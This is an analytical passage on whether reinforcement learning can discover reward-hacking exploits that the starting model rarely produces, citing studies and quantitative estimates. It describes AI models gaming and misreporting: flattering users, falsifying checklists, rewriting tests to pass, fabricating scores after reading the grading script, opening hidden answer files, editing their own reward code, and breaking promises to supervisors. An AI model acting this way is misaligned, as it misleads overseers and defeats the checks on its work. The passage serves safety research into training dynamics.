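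Judging validity is also difficult. In the printed solution about residents and their possessions, the starting model reaches the right answer, 73, by a sound method. But it adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024 and later writes 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel. Whether this shows that the model can solve the problem depends on whether we judge the method or its execution.

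Programs are much harder to guess, but their tests can pass incorrect ones. Pass@k magnifies these grading errors just as it magnifies rare abilities. If a grader accepts 0.5% of wrong answers, a model that gets a problem wrong in all 256 attempts still has a 72% chance of having at least one accepted.

The choice of benchmark can determine the result before training begins. In the comparison of six algorithms, the starting model already solved 96.2% of MATH500 at k = 256, so training could add less than 4 percentage points. The synthetic tasks leave far more room for improvement, but their designers chose them because the necessary skills combine neatly. Neither kind of benchmark shows how often useful new combinations of skills arise in ordinary training.

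"Absent" is the least settled term in the debate. A language model's softmax gives every token some probability, so without a cutoff such as top-p, every finite answer has a probability above zero. The strong version, read literally, is therefore true of any training method, including distillation. Testing it requires a threshold below which an answer counts as absent, and studies choose different ones. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond the model if 128 attempts all fail. In their own example, a problem takes five steps, each with a 30% chance of success, so the model gets all five right in 0.24% of attempts. Such a problem would appear to be beyond the model in 73% of tests with 128 attempts, but in only 8% of tests with 1,024.

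A training run also spreads its attempts over many problems, whereas a pass@k test makes many attempts at each one. The Qwen3-4B run of Zhang and colleagues sampled about 471,000 rollouts over roughly 17,000 problems, or about 28 per problem. If the model initially finds a solution specific to one problem in 1 of 10,000 attempts, the run would almost certainly never sample it. But a habit that works on every problem and starts at the same rate would appear about 47 times across the run, even though a test with 1,024 attempts on one problem would miss it 90% of the time. Pass@k on individual problems is therefore a poor guide to whether training can find a general habit, such as an exploit that fools the grader on every prompt.

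## Can training find an exploit that the starting model never produces?

If training can only amplify what the policy already samples, some exploits should be out of reach. The argument has three steps:

1. Training reinforces only behaviour that the policy samples.
2. A run will not sample an exploit whose starting rate is negligible.
3. Training therefore can't make that exploit common.

If the argument is sound, a developer could measure starting rates once, before training, and ignore every exploit that is rare enough.

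An exploit that the model "never" produces is one so rare that it is very unlikely to appear during the run, so what counts as "never" depends on the run's length. An exploit that appears on average once in 10 million rollouts has a 0.8% chance of appearing in 76,800 rollouts, the size of one run by Lyu and colleagues. In a run as long as DeepSeek's, with 5.3 million rollouts, the chance is about 41%.

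An update acts directly only on sampled answers, but it also changes the probability of answers that the policy hasn't sampled, because all answers depend on the same parameters. This is how hacks spread between prompts, and how Chen and colleagues made correct answers more likely by discouraging wrong ones. If the starting model produces an exploit at a negligible rate, that therefore rules out discovery only if the rate stays negligible throughout the run. The developer must also have measured the starting rate properly, and a test can miss exploits if it gives the model a single short attempt or looks only for known tricks.

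### Milder exploits as steps to stronger ones

Suppose a policy uses a mild exploit in 0.1% of its rollouts, and one in 10,000 of those rollouts goes on to use a severe exploit. The severe exploit then starts at one in 10 million rollouts. If training spreads the mild exploit to 80% of rollouts and nothing else changes, the severe exploit's rate rises to one in 12,500. At 256 rollouts per step, it would appear about once every 49 steps.

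The starting policy would need 10 million rollouts on average to produce the severe exploit. If training reinforces a mild exploit first, the policy needs about 1,000 rollouts to find the mild one, some time for it to become more common, and another 12,500 rollouts to find the severe one. The policy doesn't need to plan the first step, since many early exploits happen by accident.

The severe exploit has no advantage on prompts where the mild one already earns the full reward. It is more likely to spread where the mild one no longer works, for example because the developer has patched it or moved the model to a new task.

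In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues built a sequence of tasks in which models could earn reward by flattering users and falsifying records. Models that learned to do this sometimes went on to edit the code that computed their own reward, although they had never trained on that task. Denison and colleagues speculated that, without the earlier tasks, such serious behaviour might be "too complex to be discovered via exploration".

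McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on a small scale in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. They used expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning that samples many attempts, keeps those above a reward threshold and fine-tunes the model on them. The model could reach the threshold only by gaming the task. The table shows how many successful attempts the model produced at each stage, after fine-tuning on the earlier stages.

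| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the user's philosophical views | 336 | 310 | 282 |
| Praise bad poetry | 20 | 10 | 59 |
| Report an unfinished checklist as complete, first version | too few to continue | too few to continue | 19 |
| The same, second version | not reached | not reached | 342 |

Before any fine-tuning, gpt-4o-mini never gamed the second checklist task in 10,000 attempts, so its rate was probably below 0.03%. In run 3, the fine-tuned model gamed it 342 times within a budget of 100,000 tokens. If each attempt took only 50 tokens, the budget covered 2,000 attempts. A developer who assumed the starting rate of 0.03% would have expected an average of 0.6 successes in that many attempts.

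The step was short because the two checklist tasks are nearly the same. In the other two runs, the model had learned to flatter but still falsified the first checklist too rarely for training to continue. The original argument therefore applies at each step, based on the rate the model has reached by then.

An exploit's rate can also fall before it rises. *From Rebound to Remedy* trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems where the model could replace the test function. In the first ten steps, many rollouts replaced it, but mostly with real tests, which the model's own solution then failed. The models then attempted the problems honestly until about step 25, after which they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with statements that only printed something and could not fail. Both models followed this pattern in all five runs.

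The paper suggests that the model learned what a passing answer looks like from the honest attempts. A simpler explanation is that there had always been a few rewrites that used harmless print statements, and training reinforced those because they earned the reward. Either way, a developer who measured hacking around step 20 would have seen it declining.

Whether hacking returned depended on how often honest answers earned reward. Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving easier problems honestly and never went back to hacking, although Llama returned to it. When the researchers limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner.

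### Searching within one rollout

A model can also look for an exploit during a single rollout by trying something, seeing the result and trying again. McKee-Reid and colleagues tested this without fine-tuning. The model attempted the second checklist task, saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to do better and tried again with all of this in its context.

With reflection, gpt-4o-mini gamed the task in about 2% of rollouts. Ten independent attempts, each with a 0.03% chance of gaming it, would succeed in at most 0.3% of rollouts, so reflection did more than give the model extra tries. More capable models rarely gamed the task in a single attempt, but reflection raised their rates much more, to 97% of rollouts for one model.

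In a second set of training runs, the researchers used reflection to collect the training examples. The model had up to five attempts per rollout, but they fine-tuned it only on the successful attempt, leaving out the failed ones before it. In two of three runs, the fine-tuned model later edited its own reward function a few times when given only a single attempt. It never did so in the runs without reflection, but only one of those runs got far enough to include this test.

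A model that can use tools can find an exploit without seeing its reward, by inspecting the environment. In one case from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the script that checked submissions and worked out that the script never loaded the trained model. It then invented plausible scores and submitted them with an empty model file.

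A model that hadn't read the script would have been very unlikely to submit this exact exploit. But suppose a model opens the script in one rollout out of 20 and exploits what it finds in a tenth of those. The exploit then appears in one rollout out of 200. The model doesn't need to have seen the flaw before, because this rate depends on how often it opens the script, recognises the flaw and uses it.

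*Hack-Verifiable Environments* examined how such a search develops over a longer period. Each model played 20 sequences of ten Wordle games and remembered the earlier games in each sequence. The models could also access a simulated file system where the researchers had hidden a file containing the answer. Opening that file counted as a hack.

Three of the five models hacked, often only after several games. Once a model had opened the file, it almost always opened it again in later games. The researchers did no training, so the models' weights stayed the same and only their context changed.

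After the first hack, the context contains the location of the answer, and using it again takes a single command. This is a more ordinary explanation for repeated hacking than the paper's description of it as "addictive". Some sequences may also have involved more exploration from the start, in which case an early hack would predict later ones even if it had no effect on them. But that wouldn't explain why the first hack often came late, which suggests that the model's accumulated experience mattered. The other two models never hacked in this set-up, so a longer rollout doesn't guarantee that a model will find the exploit.

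If a developer trained a model on ten-game rollouts and rewarded every win, finding the file early would earn more reward than finding it late. GRPO would reinforce the whole rollout, including the commands that searched the file system. Later policies would probably search sooner, though the experiment didn't test this.

An exploit that the model finds by searching within a rollout is still a sampled exploit, so such searches are consistent with the claim that training needs one. But measuring the starting model's exploit rate in single games would have missed many of these hacks. The test has to use rollouts as long as those in training, with the same tools, memory and feedback.

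### Models that study the grader

Training can also make a model more likely to look for flaws in general. This would raise the rates of exploits that aren't on a developer's list of known exploits, so the list would be a poor guide to which exploits to expect.

The gap between the two DeepSeek models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is consistent with this. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks. It can't have practised on these tasks, because the benchmark is newer than both models. Skill alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since V3 completed 77.8% of the tasks and R1-Zero 81.2%.

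But all of the training after pretraining differed between V3 and R1-Zero, so supervised fine-tuning might have made V3 less inclined to exploit, rather than reinforcement learning making R1-Zero more inclined. Measuring the exploit rate of their shared pretrained model would help distinguish these explanations, but that model was not among the 13 in the benchmark.

OpenAI's models differ in the same direction, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for the reasoning model o3, and the same confounds apply. But newer models don't always exploit more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used exploits in 3.9% of cases, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none.

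*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides more direct evidence. It measures how much a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The researchers changed these beliefs by fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents, because a capable model may recognise a test if it is asked directly or given a description of a grader in the prompt.

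The method trains two copies of the same model. The first copy trains on documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The second trains on documents with these preferences reversed. If the first copy writes 90% of its programs in the style its documents attribute to the grader, and the second writes 20% of its programs in that same style, the gap in the grader's favour is 70 percentage points. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how a model behaves, so they contain no model behaviour to imitate.

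They applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the opposing party was the leadership, users or an invented European law. Gaps between these other parties changed much less, so it is unlikely that the grader's gap grew just because later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents.

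The researchers then used the same method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late checkpoint mostly followed the grader.

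Training that rewards exploits seems to have a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained GPT-OSS-120B in programming environments where it learned to modify the tests. On short Python tasks, the trained model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the gap only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so what they had learned was broader than those specific exploits.

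These results do not directly show how a model discovers new exploits. The documents told the model what the grader would reward, while a model in training has to find a flaw for itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, Højmark and colleagues note that exploiting a flaw and thinking about the grader do not imply each other. A model can learn to skip difficult tests without ever thinking about its grader, and a model that thinks about its grader can earn its reward honestly.

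Training could make a rare exploit more common by first making the model read the grading script more often. If a model reads the script in 0.1% of rollouts and exploits a particular flaw in 1% of those, the exploit occurs in one of every 100,000 rollouts. Raising the share of rollouts that read the script to 30% would raise the exploit's rate to 0.3%, and exploits of other flaws visible in the script would increase by the same factor. There is some evidence for this step, since o3 checkpoints sometimes searched for the grading script and read it, in up to a third of samples on evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking. However, both early and late checkpoints did this, so the observation doesn't show that training increased the habit.

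The upward trend also comes from a single run of one model family. It was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. vigji did not find a similar increase in Olmo 3. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore plausibly makes models better at finding unfamiliar exploits, but this has not been established.

Training can also reinforce reward-seeking only if the model has some probability of it to begin with. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, a low starting probability can be enough if the training environments are varied.

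### The same limit can hide good behaviour

The limit on exploration applies to intended solutions too. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid games from 2017 into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the games, using GRPO with groups of 4 rollouts. Each game has an observed reward, which is used in training, and a hidden reward, which measures whether the agent did what the designer wanted.

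In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track, but it earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models settled on this strategy immediately and never sampled the policy of completing laps.

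Exploration may not fully explain this, though. An untrained Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters did complete laps, for a hidden reward of 48, but its observed reward was only 24, barely higher than for the exploit. Even if the smaller models had sampled a lap, GRPO would have had little difference in reward to reinforce.

In a second game, Absent Supervisor, the agent should avoid a shortcut, but taking it carries no penalty when no supervisor is present and so earns more observed reward than avoiding it. More exploration wouldn't solve this problem, because the training reward favours the wrong behaviour. A prompt that encouraged exploration only made the model settle on the shortcut later.

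Island Navigation is better evidence for the limit on exploration, because its observed and hidden rewards are the same. The agent should walk to a goal without entering the water. Every step costs a point, and entering the water ends the game. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, which earned more than wandering around until time ran out. Reaching the goal would have earned far more. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model scored about 45, close to the maximum, but other runs of the same model didn't reliably learn to reach the goal.

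A small entropy bonus made no difference to these failures, and one ten times larger made the models write incoherent text. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that entropy bonuses vary individual tokens, whereas the agent needed to stick to a different plan for many moves. They also tried an algorithm that assigns credit to individual moves, but the models still walked into the water. Assigning credit more precisely can't reinforce a successful route that the model never sampled.

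More exploration could help a policy find honest solutions that compete with its exploits, but could also help it find exploits that were previously too rare to sample.

### The version that survives

The original argument fails because it assumes that the starting rate applies to the whole run. Training still can't directly reinforce an exploit until the current policy samples it. The expected number of exploits in a run depends on the rates that the policy reaches during training, and if that number is far below 1, the run is very unlikely to find an exploit. A low starting rate guarantees such a low number only if the later rates also stay low, which is most plausible in a short run where no related behaviour is spreading.

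In the example with the mild and severe exploits, if the severe exploit stayed at its starting rate, the chance of sampling it at least once in 300 steps of 256 rollouts would be 0.8%. If the mild exploit instead reaches 80% of rollouts by step 100 and stays there, the remaining 200 steps contain about four severe exploits on average, and the chance of at least one is about 98%.

Developers therefore need to measure again during training, but looking for the severe exploit directly may not help. A sample of 10,000 rollouts at step 100 would contain about 8,000 mild exploits but only 0.8 severe ones on average, so it could easily contain no severe ones.
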